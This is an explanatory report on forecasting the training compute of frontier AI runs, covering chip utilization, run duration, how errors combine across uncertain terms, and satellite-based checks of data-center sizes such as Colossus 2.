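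Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that training would use 40% of the 8-bit peak, or about 800 trillion useful FLOP/s per H100. That is twice what Meta achieved at 16 bits and 2.3 times what DeepSeek achieved with 8-bit training. At DeepSeek's efficiency, a quarter of the H100s shipped in 2024 could support a training run of about 2.6e27 FLOP, rather than the 6e27 that Epoch thought possible. The switch to 8-bit training was also incomplete in 2026, when Reflection pre-trained Beam mostly at 16 bits.

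A reasonable assumption for pre-training is an overall utilization of 25% of the 16-bit peak, with a range of 16% to 40%. The range extends a factor of 1.6 either way, which is about the same as the error in a developer's share of world compute and well below the factor of 2.6 for the run share. Beam's 13% falls below the range, but a full run with the fixes made near the end of its run would have reached 17% or more. Utilization is therefore one of the smaller sources of error in a pre-training forecast, provided the forecaster applies it to the 16-bit peak speed.

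For reinforcement learning, the plausible range is about 2% to 20%, a factor of three either side of 6%. The effect on the whole run depends on how much chip time goes to reinforcement learning. The table assumes 25% for pre-training.

| Share of chip time on reinforcement learning | Overall, if it runs at 20% | At 6% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Half | 23% | 16% | 14% |
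| 90% | 21% | 8% | 4% |

If pre-training and reinforcement learning split the time evenly, the uncertainty is modest, because pre-training supplies most of the FLOP. When reinforcement learning takes 90% of the time, the highest and lowest utilization values differ by a factor of five, and utilization becomes as large a source of error as the run share. Dean expects post-training to reach 90% of the time in 2027. A forecaster who assumed the usual 40% utilization for such a run would overstate its training compute by a factor of two to nine.

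## How long the run lasts

Duration is the last term in the supply formula. Developers know it exactly, but the largest ones have mostly stopped publishing it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several of the most compute-intensive recent models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have no disclosed training time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that training compute was among the topics they disclose least. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

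### The record so far

Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 language models released since 2020 that have estimated training times. Each was among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Their training times grew about 1.4-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 1.5. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which starts in 2018, found that training time grew 1.53-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. By those figures, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Using the first analysis's rate of 1.4-fold a year, they account for about a fifth of the fivefold annual growth since 2020.

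The few known durations are mostly two to five months. Llama 3.1 405B took 72 days, and GPT-4.5 probably took 90 to 165. DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours imply about 54 days on its 2,048 chips. Beam, from November 2026, took 22 days of pre-training and four weeks of reinforcement learning. It was much smaller than frontier models, so it's weak evidence about whether the frontier trend has continued.

Data on a wider range of models are less consistent. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship program between Epoch AI and Harvard students, considered 746 runs but had enough information on only 95. The longest, in 2019, took six months. Average length showed no trend, although the longest run of each year tended to get longer. Extending that noisy trend gives 6.6 months for the longest run of 2030. However, an update from Epoch AI at the top of the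 post cites better data, in which the training runs of notable models became about 30% longer each year over a decade. At that rate, recent 90-day runs would lengthen to about nine months by the end of the 2020s.

### Why a longer run can produce a worse model

A developer who wants the best model by a fixed date has to decide when to start training. Starting earlier gives the run more time, but starting later gives it better chips, better algorithms and a larger budget. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated the best compromise.

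Suppose these improvements raise the value of a day's training at a continuous rate *g* a year. If progress is threefold a year, *g* is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. A run that lasts *T* years and ends on a fixed date has to start *T* years before it, when a day of training was worth less by a factor of exp(−*gT*). The whole run is therefore worth:

value = *T* × exp(−*gT*)

The slope of this curve is exp(−*gT*) × (1 − *gT*). It is positive for short runs, negative for long ones and zero at *T* = 1 ÷ *g*, so that length gives the highest value:

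3x a year: 1 ÷ 1.10 = 0.91 years, or about 11 months

10x a year: 1 ÷ 2.30 = 0.43 years, or about 5 months

The next table gives the value of other lengths as a percentage of the maximum.

| Length of run | Progress of 3x a year | Progress of 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 41% | 71% |
| 3 months | 57% | 88% |
| 6 months | 86% | 99% |
| 9 months | 98% | 83% |
| 12 months | almost 100% | 63% |
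| 18 months | 86% | 30% |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak. If progress is tenfold a year, a developer that trains for three months instead of five loses only 12% of the value, and it may accept that loss to plan around a competitor's release. Runs much shorter than the optimum are therefore unsurprising.

The result depends heavily on which kinds of progress *g* includes. With their 2022 growth rates, Sevilla and colleagues get 3.6 years if *g* includes only hardware improvements, 1.2 years if it also includes better algorithms, and 6.5 months if it includes rising budgets too. Epoch AI later updated the case with hardware and algorithms, using annual progress of threefold in algorithms and 1.35-fold in hardware performance per dollar. This gave a best length of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

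More recent inputs give a shorter run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for software progress, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Together these rates imply a run of 4.4 months, or 3 to 11 months across the software range. But 4.4 months is probably too short, because the tenfold guess includes better data and post-training. A developer doesn't have to delay a run to wait for some of those improvements, because it can add them after the run has started.

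The formula also maximizes the quality of the finished model rather than the FLOP used to train it. Better algorithms make each FLOP more useful but don't add any, so a developer that only wanted the most training compute by a given date would ignore algorithmic progress and train for longer. At the 2022 rates, with no upgrades during the run, the best length would be 9.1 months instead of 6.5, and the longer figure is more relevant to a compute ceiling.

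### Changing chips or methods midway

The simple formula assumes that a developer makes every choice at the start. In practice, it can save the state of the run, add chips and continue. If money that arrives later can buy chips for a run already in progress, the developer has no reason to wait for a larger budget before starting, and budget growth no longer affects the best run length. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer keeps buying chips during the run but can't change its algorithms. The best length in that case is 10.2 months, compared with 6.5 months if the chips are fixed too.

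That case still uses the 2022 growth rates. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. The same equation gives a run of about six months with that rate, the newer hardware figure and threefold algorithmic progress a year. If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, it gives just under four months.

Epoch AI believes that adding chips partway through a run is possible with enough engineering effort. Google's small Decoupled DiLoCo tests, which combined two generations of TPU in one run without harming the model, support this. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* also reports a second-hand claim from members of EleutherAI, an open AI research group, that OpenAI changed hardware partway through training GPT-4 and that this made the run longer.

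Developers can also change methods during a run. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* pointed out that developers routinely save their runs in case of crashes and can resume them with an improved learning method. Reflection did something similar when it fixed its software at a planned restart late in Beam's pre-training. A new architecture with a different number of parameters is harder to introduce and usually means starting again. If developers could add every improvement during a run, *g* would be zero and the formula would set no limit on the run's length.

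Other assumptions fit the data badly. New chips arrive every year or two, not continuously, so delaying a three-month run by a month usually brings no better hardware. The 95 runs in the 2023 dataset used chips that were on average 2.5 years old, and shorter runs didn't use better chips. The researchers were more than 95% confident that the formula did not describe how developers had chosen how long their runs would last.

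Developers can also rent chips, or buy them and keep using them after the run. Either option makes a short run on many chips cheaper than the formula implies, at least until the run reaches the limits on parallel work. This favours runs shorter than 1 ÷ *g*.

The formula is therefore more useful as an upper limit than as a forecast. In its update to the 2023 post, Epoch AI still argues for a limit of about a year, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. It thinks developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later.

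### Slower growth after one year

If training runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only as fast as the computing power behind each run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates when this would happen if runs were limited to one year. Of 42 frontier language models released since 2020, only 19 had estimates of both training compute and duration. For each of the 19, Epoch divided compute by duration to get the speed of the run, then multiplied by the number of seconds in a year to get the compute that the same hardware would have delivered in a one-year run.

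| Measure | Growth per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Actual training compute | 4.8x | 4.1–5.6 |
| Compute in a run of one year | 3.2x | 2.3–4.3 |

Actual compute starts lower but grows faster, because real runs have been getting longer. The two trends meet in March 2029, with a 90% range of February 2028 to November 2030. If growth then fell from 4.8x to 3.2x a year, a tenfold increase in training compute would take two years instead of about a year and a half. Three years after the trends meet, the largest run would use 3.4 times less compute than if the faster growth had continued.

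The slowdown could be sharper. The 3.2x estimate is based on just 19 models, and another estimate in the same analysis has the computing power of frontier runs growing about 2.4x a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take 2.6 years.

The date depends mostly on the assumed limit. Epoch AI has also published a version with the 8.6-month limit, which training runs would reach in May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. If runs could last three years, they would reach the limit in 2031. The range around the March 2029 estimate doesn't include this uncertainty, because it is calculated with the limit fixed at one year.

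Even the starting run length is unclear. Calculating backwards from the crossing dates gives about five months for frontier runs in late 2026 under the one-year analysis, and about seven under the 8.6-month version. New disclosures could resolve this, but Epoch AI lists no newer projection among its scaling research from April to November 2026.

Developers could delay the slowdown by adding chips to their runs faster. But the computing power of frontier runs has already grown about as fast as the world's stock of Nvidia chips, so they would need a growing share of that stock. Epoch AI has suggested that developers could sustain fivefold growth for another year or two by devoting a larger share of their own compute to training.

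### Which date to use for the chip stock

A developer usually has more chips when it releases a model than it had during the training run, so multiplying the run's length by the number of chips at release usually overestimates the run's size. This mistake is easy to make because release dates are public and training dates usually aren't.

The table shows how much the chip stock on the release date overstates the chips available to a run that lasts six months and ends three months before the model comes out. The number of chips in the run grows as fast as the stock in the middle column and stays constant in the last column.

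| Stock and its growth | Chips added throughout | Chips fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| World's compute, 2.6x a year | 1.6 times too high | 2.0 times too high |
| Largest data center, doubling every 7 months | 1.8 times too high | 2.4 times too high |
| OpenAI's compute, 4x a year | 2.0 times too high | 2.8 times too high |

The error is largest for fast-growing developers, which are also the most likely to do the largest run. OpenAI had about 200,000 H100e in the middle of GPT-4.5's training and released the model in February 2025. If OpenAI's compute grew steadily over 2025, it had about 490,000 H100e by the release. Applying the run share to that fleet would make the estimate of the run's size almost 2.5 times too large.

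The same mistake is possible with a single site. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 on 17 February 2025, the month xAI released Grok 3. Using the later figure for the Grok 3 training run would assume twice as many chips as the site had five months earlier.

If the developer adds chips throughout the run, the stock at the midpoint is a good approximation of the average stock. For a six-month run and a stock that grows fourfold a year, it is about 2% below the true average. If the number of chips is fixed, the right figure is the stock on the starting date. The delay between selling a chip and switching it on needs a separate correction.

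For the same reason, doubling the duration doesn't double the compute if the end date stays the same. A six-month run has to start three months earlier than a three-month run. If the chip stock grows fourfold a year and the number of chips in a run is fixed at the start, the longer run begins with 29% fewer chips and delivers only 1.4 times the compute. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, the source of many of the ceilings discussed so far, allows runs of two to nine months, so the starting stock can differ considerably across that range.

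### Several models from one base

A developer often pre-trains one base model and then post-trains it several times, releasing a new version each time. Treating the series as one run can overstate both the run's duration and its training compute.

Suppose pre-training takes three months and 100 units of compute. The developer then makes three versions, one after another, each with two months of post-training that uses 50 units. If every version starts from the original base, each takes 150 units and five months to train. Counting the series as a single run gives 250 units over nine months, 67% more compute than went into any one model. Adding up the three models' separate totals gives 450 units, which overstates the compute used because it counts the base three times.

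If each version instead continues from the previous one, the third version contains all the earlier training, so its total is 250 units. Its duration is still only the nine months of active training, even if the releases are spread over two years and the chips did other work in between. Since the stages may use different numbers of chips at different utilization, a forecaster should calculate the compute of each stage separately and add the results.

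## How the errors combine

Training compute is a product of uncertain terms, so the error in a forecast depends on how the errors in those terms combine. The best-documented example is a 2024 Epoch AI study that estimated the largest training run chip production would allow in 2030. Its middle value was 9e29 FLOP, and its 80% range ran from 1e29 to 5e30, a factor of 50. That leaves a one-in-ten chance of a value below the range and the same chance of one above it. Epoch AI's newer data mostly use 90% ranges.

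### The 2030 estimate step by step

The calculation starts from annual chip production, which Epoch AI expected to grow by 30% to 100% a year. TSMC had forecast that demand for AI servers would grow by 50% a year, which Epoch AI took to mean about 35% more chips after subtracting expected price rises. AMD's forecast of 70% growth implied about 60% more chips, and packaging capacity had recently grown by as much as 100% in a year. Epoch AI also assumed that new chips would get 44% faster each year. At the middle of the growth range, 61%, the computing power produced each year grows 1.61 × 1.44 ≈ 2.3-fold.

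If the world's stock grows at that rate from 2 million H100s in 2024, it reaches about 240 million H100e at the end of 2029 and 550 million a year later. The study's middle estimate implies about 385 million, which is consistent with a date during 2030. The study gives its full range in FLOP per year, which converts to 80 million to 1.6 billion H100e at 40% utilization.

After the earlier allowances for developer share and for serving users, one run can use 16% to 40% of that stock, with a central estimate of 26%. The study's summary gives a wider range, 10% to 40%.

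With the study's 40% utilization of the 8-bit peak and a run of 4.2 months, or 1.1e7 seconds, the middle case is:

100 million chips × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 1.1e7 seconds ≈ 9e29 FLOP

In the table, the world stock and the middle duration follow from the study's other figures.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock in 2030 | 80 million H100e | 385 million | 1.6 billion |
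| Fraction available to one run | 16% | 26% | 40% |
| Chips in the run | 20 million H100e | 100 million | 400 million |
| Duration | 2 months | 4.2 months | 9 months |
| Training compute | 1e29 FLOP | 9e29 | 5e30 |

The bottom row is the product of the numbers above it only in the middle column. Multiplying all the low values gives 5e28 FLOP, and multiplying all the high ones gives 1.2e31, which is more than 200 times as large. The published range is narrower because it comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. For each input, Epoch AI chose a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile and fitted a curve through them. It kept percentages between 0% and 100% and didn't allow production to shrink.

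### Why errors add as logarithms

A simple formula gives nearly the same answer as a simulation and shows which inputs matter. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its terms, so errors that multiply in the original units add up in logarithms. The variance of the total, which measures its spread, is then:

Var(ln *C*) = Σ *σᵢ*² + 2 Σ *ρᵢⱼ* *σᵢ* *σⱼ*

*C* is the training compute, and *σᵢ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of term *i*. The second sum adds the covariance terms, counting each pair once. *ρᵢⱼ* is the correlation between the errors in terms *i* and *j*, and ranges from −1 to 1. If the errors are independent, every *ρ* is zero and only the first sum remains.

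Forecasters often assume that each term is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The 90% range of a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle. If the top of a term's range is *R* times the bottom, *σ* is therefore ln *R* ÷ 3.29. The 3.29 is the same for every term and cancels, which leaves a rule that needs only the ranges:

(ln *R* of the product)² = (ln *R₁*)² + (ln *R₂*)² + (ln *R₃*)² + …

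Suppose a forecaster gives the four 90% ranges below, most of them taken from the 2024 study. After six years, annual chip production would be (2 ÷ 1.3)^6 ≈ 13 times as high with 100% annual growth as with 30%.

| Term | 90% range | Top ÷ bottom (*R*) | ln *R* | (ln *R*)² | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth over six years | 30–100% a year | 13.3 | 2.58 | 6.68 | 60% |
| Duration | 2–9 months | 4.5 | 1.50 | 2.26 | 20% |
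| Developer share | 10–40% | 4.0 | 1.39 | 1.92 | 17% |
| Utilization | 30–50% | 1.7 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 2% |
| Product | | 28 | 3.34 | 11.13 | |

Multiplying the four ratios gives nearly 400, but the 90% range of the product spans only a factor of 28. A spread of 400 would require all four terms to be at the same end of their ranges. Each term has a 5% chance of falling below its range, so if the errors are independent, the chance that all four do is one in 160,000.

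Squaring the logarithms makes the widest range dominate. Knowing the exact utilization would narrow the span only from 28 to 27, while knowing the exact growth rate would narrow it to 8. Growth matters so much here because its error compounds. After one year its range spans a factor of 1.5, which is narrower than the range for utilization. It becomes wider than the range for duration after three and a half years, and after about five years growth contributes more variance than the other three terms together.

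The logarithmic rule closely matches a published simulation. Epoch AI estimated Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 by multiplying three quantities, each with a 90% range: Google's chips (4.25 to 5.85 million H100e), the fraction in operation (55% to 88%) and DeepMind's share of that (32% to 67%). The simulated range was 1.01 to 2.55 million H100e, a span of 2.52. The rule gives a span of 2.54, while multiplying the three low ends together and the three high ends together gives 4.6.

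### Common mistakes with ranges

The rule works at any confidence level, provided all the inputs use the same one. The study's ranges for growth and duration are 80% ranges. If the other two are as well, the span of 28 is also an 80% span, and the 90% span is 72. The conversion multiplies the logarithm of the span by 1.645 ÷ 1.282, or 1.28. Epoch AI made this kind of correction when it estimated the number of Trainium2 chips at an Amazon data center in Mississippi. Its 80% range of 213,000 to 480,000 became a 90% range of about 190,000 to 540,000.

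Choosing the middle of a range can also introduce an error. The halfway point between two and nine months is 5.5 months, but the middle on a logarithmic scale is 4.2 months. If a forecaster uses the ordinary halfway point for all four terms in the example, the result is 1.9 times too high.

The average outcome is also higher than the median, because a product can exceed its median by more than it can fall short. For a log-normal forecast with a 90% span of 28, the average is about 1.7 times the median. Someone planning electricity demand might reasonably want the average, but the median is the right choice for finding the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below.

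The thirteenfold span for growth also depends on two simplifications. It covers only chips made in the final year, but a developer can also train on chips from earlier years. With the study's 44% annual speed gain, the span for the accumulated stock would be about 10. The calculation also assumes one growth rate for all six years. If each year's growth varied independently within the same range, good and bad years would partly cancel, and the span for growth would shrink from 13 to 3. The span of the whole forecast would then be 11. Actual growth probably falls between these two cases, because a new packaging line raises output for years but manufacturers revise their plans within months.

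### When the errors are related

Positive correlation between two terms widens the result's uncertainty range, because the terms tend to be too high or too low together. Negative correlation narrows the range, because their errors partly cancel.

Strong demand for AI probably makes chip supply and the leading developers' share of it move together. If customers pay well for AI, chipmakers expand production and the leading developers can afford a larger share of the chips. But strong demand also attracts competitors who want the same chips, which could weaken the correlation.

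Supply and duration probably move in opposite directions, because faster hardware progress raises the stock measured in H100e but favours shorter runs. Utilization should also fall as clusters grow, because more chips mean more communication and more failures.

The next table applies a moderate correlation of 0.5 to the four-term example.

| Correlation | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| Growth and developer share, +0.5 | 46 |
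| Growth and duration, −0.5 | 15 |
| Both of these | 27 |
| Growth and utilization, −0.5 | 23 |

The two larger effects nearly cancel, so ignoring both would give about the right range by luck. Including only the positive correlation would make the range much too wide. The correlation with utilization matters less because the range for utilization is narrow.

Epoch AI's 2024 study set a correlation of −0.7 between training duration and the growth of chip efficiency, which agrees with the argument above. But it set +0.5 between duration and the growth of chip production, on the grounds that developers would train for longer if chip manufacturing were a large constraint. That reasoning implies a negative correlation, because runs would be longer when production grew slowly. The study has the same mismatch between duration and the growth of power capacity. A positive correlation might still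 be right for another reason, for example if enthusiasm for scaling led to both more chips and longer runs.

The sign of the correlation between growth and duration greatly affects the span. In the four-term example, a correlation of +0.5 gives a span of 48, compared with 15 for −0.5. A positive correlation may also explain why the published range for 2030 is so wide. A 20-fold range for chips and a 4.5-fold range for duration would combine to a span of about 29 if they were independent, but the published span is 50. A correlation of +0.5 would raise the combined span to about 53. This reconstruction is rough, because the −0.7 correlation works in the other direction and Epoch AI rounded the published figures heavily. The study lists no correlations for developer share or utilization.

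Shared data also make errors correlated, and the sign of the correlation depends on which figure is wrong. To estimate Google's share of the world's chips in early 2024, Epoch AI divided Google's TPUs by a world total that included them. If its TPU count was too high, both the share and the total were too high, and multiplying them compounds the errors. If Omdia, the analyst firm that supplied several of the Nvidia figures, counted too many H100s, the total was too high and Google's share too low, so the errors cancel in the product.

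The same example shows why combining the extremes of related quantities can mislead. Google had 400,000 to 1.4 million H100e, and the world had 1.5 to 3.5 million. Dividing Google's lowest figure by the world's highest, and Google's highest by the world's lowest, gives a share of 11% to 93%. But Google couldn't have had 1.4 million if the world had only 1.5 million. Epoch AI estimated a share of 20% to 50%.

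SemiAnalysis appears in even more places. Epoch AI uses its figures for chip prices, rental prices, Huawei's output and the growth of Trainium production, and cites it when judging how much of Google's and Meta's compute goes to their AI labs. If SemiAnalysis tends to err in one direction, several terms that look independent will have correlated errors.

For the same reason, agreement between forecasts isn't always good evidence that they are right. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100e by December 2027. His growth rate is close to the middle of Epoch AI's range for production, which is 2.3-fold a year. But both forecasts start from the same supply-chain bottlenecks, and Epoch AI thanks Dean in its study.

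Sometimes even the sign of a correlation between errors is unclear. Epoch AI treats the errors in its estimates of Google's Nvidia chips and TPUs as independent, which it calls a simplification. A mistake about Google's total spending would push both estimates in the same direction, while a mistake about how Google divided its spending would push them in opposite directions. The choice hardly matters here, since Google's total is 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e with independent errors and would be 4.0 to 6.1 million with perfectly correlated errors.

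### The smallest of several limits

Some parts of a forecast take a minimum instead of a product. Chip output, for example, depends on whichever of packaging, memory and logic runs out first. Estimating the median of each limit and then taking the smallest median overestimates output.

Suppose the median forecasts for packaging and memory are each enough for one million chips, and their errors are independent. Output exceeds a million only if both limits do, which has a one in four chance. If each 90% range extends a factor of 1.5 either way, the median output is 870,000 chips. A third limit of the same kind would lower the median to 820,000.

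The effect is smaller when one limit is clearly tighter. If the median limit is 900,000 chips for memory and 1.06 million for packaging, with the same errors as before, median output is about 840,000 chips, only 6% below the median memory limit. The effect is also smaller when the errors are positively correlated. If the errors in two equal limits have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both limits exceed their medians rises from one in four to one in three.

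The size of the largest run in 2030 depends on the lowest of four limits that Epoch AI estimated. Chip supply is one of them, and another is latency, the limit set by delays inside a cluster.

| Limit on training runs in 2030 | 80% range | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28–2e30 FLOP | 2e29 |
| Chips | 1e29–5e30 FLOP | 9e29 |
| Data | 6e28–2e32 FLOP | 3e30 |
| Latency | 3e30–1e32 FLOP | 2e31 |

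Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible, which matches the middle of the power range. But if the four limits were independent and log-normal, the median of the smallest would be about 1.1e29 FLOP, and the chance that all four allowed 2e29 would be only about one in three. The actual chance is probably higher, because Epoch AI called its estimates conservative and expected investment in chips and power to rise together, so those limits are positively correlated.

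Taking a maximum has the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimated the power limit by taking the larger of two possible runs, one on a single campus and one spread over many sites, because a developer could choose either. The largest training run in the world is also a maximum, over all developers. Suppose three developers have equal fleets and each independently picks a run share with a 90% range that extends a factor of 2.6 either side of the median. The median size of the largest run is then 1.6 times the median for any one developer. A forecast for OpenAI alone will therefore tend to underestimate the world's largest run, unless OpenAI has far more compute than its rivals.

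### Errors that a range doesn't cover

These calculations all assume that the forecaster has used the right units and definitions. If not, the whole range shifts, and adding more draws to the simulation won't correct it.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang, for example, said in October 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI worked out that he was counting dies, and each Blackwell chip has two, so the number of chips was three million. A forecaster who took six million as the number of chips and added a 20% margin of error would get a range of 4.8 to 7.2 million, all of it well above the true figure.

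Mixing up 8-bit and 16-bit speeds is just as serious. It changes the result by a factor of two, while the range for utilization in the four-term example spans only a factor of 1.7.

The 2024 study contains two figures of 100 million H100e that are easy to confuse. One is the number of chips in a single run of 9e29 FLOP. The other is the world production needed for a run of 2e29 FLOP if one developer can get only a fifth of it. Using the second figure as the chip count for one run would make the estimate five times too high. The study's 26% also already includes the 80% for training, so applying the 80% again would lower the result by a fifth.

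Biases in the same direction also multiply without cancelling. Counting chips sold instead of chips in operation inflates a developer's estimated fleet by a factor of about 1.3 when the stock triples every year. Using the fleet on the model's release date instead of during training can double the estimate, and so can confusing 8-bit and 16-bit speeds. All three mistakes together would make the estimate about five times too high.

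A forecaster can account for a problem with a definition in the model, but only if someone has thought of it. Epoch AI, for example, allowed for a 10% chance that OpenAI's published power figures included cooling. As a result, the range for OpenAI's compute extends further below the median (a factor of 1.4) than above it (a factor of 1.25).

### Which conversions matter most

The table ranks the terms by their contribution to a forecast of one developer's largest run a year ahead. An error of 2.6 means the 90% range runs from the middle value divided by 2.6 to the middle value multiplied by 2.6. These ranges are untested judgements based on the evidence for each term, and the calculation treats them as independent.

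| Term | Error, one year ahead | Share of variance | Error, five years ahead | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run share | 2.6 | 48% | 3.0 | 24% |
| Utilization | 2.0 | 25% | 3.0 | 24% |
| Duration | 1.6 | 12% | 2.1 | 11% |
| Developer share | 1.5 | 9% | 2.0 | 10% |
| Chips in operation | 1.4 | 6% | 3.5 | 31% |
| All terms together | 4.0 | | 9.4 | |

The range for utilization is wider here than for pre-training alone because nobody outside the developer knows how much of a future run will be reinforcement learning. The one-year range is 10% to 40% of the 16-bit peak. The five-year range is 6% to 55%, since 8-bit training could also raise each chip's useful speed. The range for duration is two to five months at one year and two to nine months at five years. Peak speed has no row of its own because measuring chips in H100e already accounts for it.

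A year ahead, the developer's decisions matter far more than the number of chips in existence. Knowing the world's chip stock exactly would reduce the total error only from 4.0 to 3.8, while knowing the run share would reduce it to 2.7. Starting from the developer's own fleet instead of the world total also helps a little. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is known to within a factor of about 1.3 or 1.4. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI infers from this that the fleet will more than triple. If it grows between 3-fold and 4.5-fold, its size a year later is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4. Using that factor in place of the bottom two terms in the table lowers the total error to 3.7.

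The errors rank differently for a ceiling, because the forecaster sets the run share instead of predicting it. Without the run-share error, the total error falls to a factor of 2.7 at one year and 7 at five years. But a ceiling also depends on whether the developer can connect chips at many sites. If uncertainty about that adds an error of a factor of two either way, the five-year total rises to about 8.

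Five years ahead, chip supply becomes the largest source of error, because mistakes about growth have had time to compound. Knowing future supply exactly would reduce the total error from 9.4 to 6.4, more than knowing any other term exactly would.

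## Predicted cluster sizes checked against disclosed clusters

Most of these error allowances are judgements, but forecasters can test some of them against data centers. The cooling equipment at a gigawatt data center is too large to hide, even if the company keeps its training runs secret.

A forecast can match an announcement and still be wrong. On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk declared Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". This would have appeared to confirm a forecast of a one-gigawatt (GW) site for early 2026. But according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, satellite images suggested the site had only 350 megawatts (MW) of cooling, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the power of the computing equipment running there that month at 239 MW.

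A fair check compares a forecast published before the outcome was known with an outcome in the same unit. Total facility power, for example, includes cooling, which IT power leaves out. The check must also distinguish between planned, powered and usable capacity. For Colossus 2 in January 2026, the plan was 1.5 GW, the cooling could support about 350 MW, and the chips and other equipment in use needed 239 MW.

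### How analysts measure a site

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, in which AI data centers stand out by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Its analysts count the cooling units, estimate the capacity of each from its type, size and fans, and calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

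The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT capacity. Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

Analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, at a Google building in Omaha and estimated its cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity. In other checks, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

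The method fails if analysts misidentify the cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they once mistook the fans of air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans.

Permits list the number and size of backup generators, but plans change after companies file for permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

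As with OpenAI's fleet, converting power into H100e depends on the chip types. If the owner hasn't disclosed them, Epoch AI assumes they are the types the owner was buying one quarter earlier. Any error in that assumption adds to any error in the power estimate.

### The largest sites since 2024

The next table combines Epoch AI's record up to May 2026 with its later estimates for Colossus 2.

| Date | Largest site | Owner | H100e |
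|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
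| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

Epoch AI calculated from the sites up to May that the record size grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. It expects each record size to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true size, and each date to be within three months, 80% of the time. When it varied the data randomly to reflect such errors, its growth estimate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

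The later estimates can test the trend because they were not used to calculate it. Extending the trend to 30 November 2026 gives about 1.45 million H100e, within 2% of the estimate for Colossus 2 on that date. Colossus 2 was about a third above the trend in mid-June, just after a large expansion.

A bigger site that nobody has noticed is possible but unlikely, because Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Its coverage is weaker outside the United States.

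### Which later entries have been confirmed

The best-documented entry is Colossus 2, because SpaceX described it in the filing for its stock market listing. The filing gives about 110,000 GB200 chips drawing 210 MW, then 110,000 GB300s drawing 220 MW, and a planned expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s drawing over 400 MW. Each chip counts as about 2.53 H100e, and other IT equipment adds 14% to the servers' power:

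440,000 chips × 2.53 ≈ 1.11 million H100e

(210 + 220 + 400) MW × 1.14 ≈ 946 MW

SpaceX's filing confirms the size of the first two clusters, while their dates come mostly from satellite images. The evidence for the expansion is less direct. By mid-June, Epoch AI could see enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough turbines for about 900 MW, and concluded that SpaceX had completed the expansion. The images are good evidence of powered capacity, but they can't show whether every chip was running.

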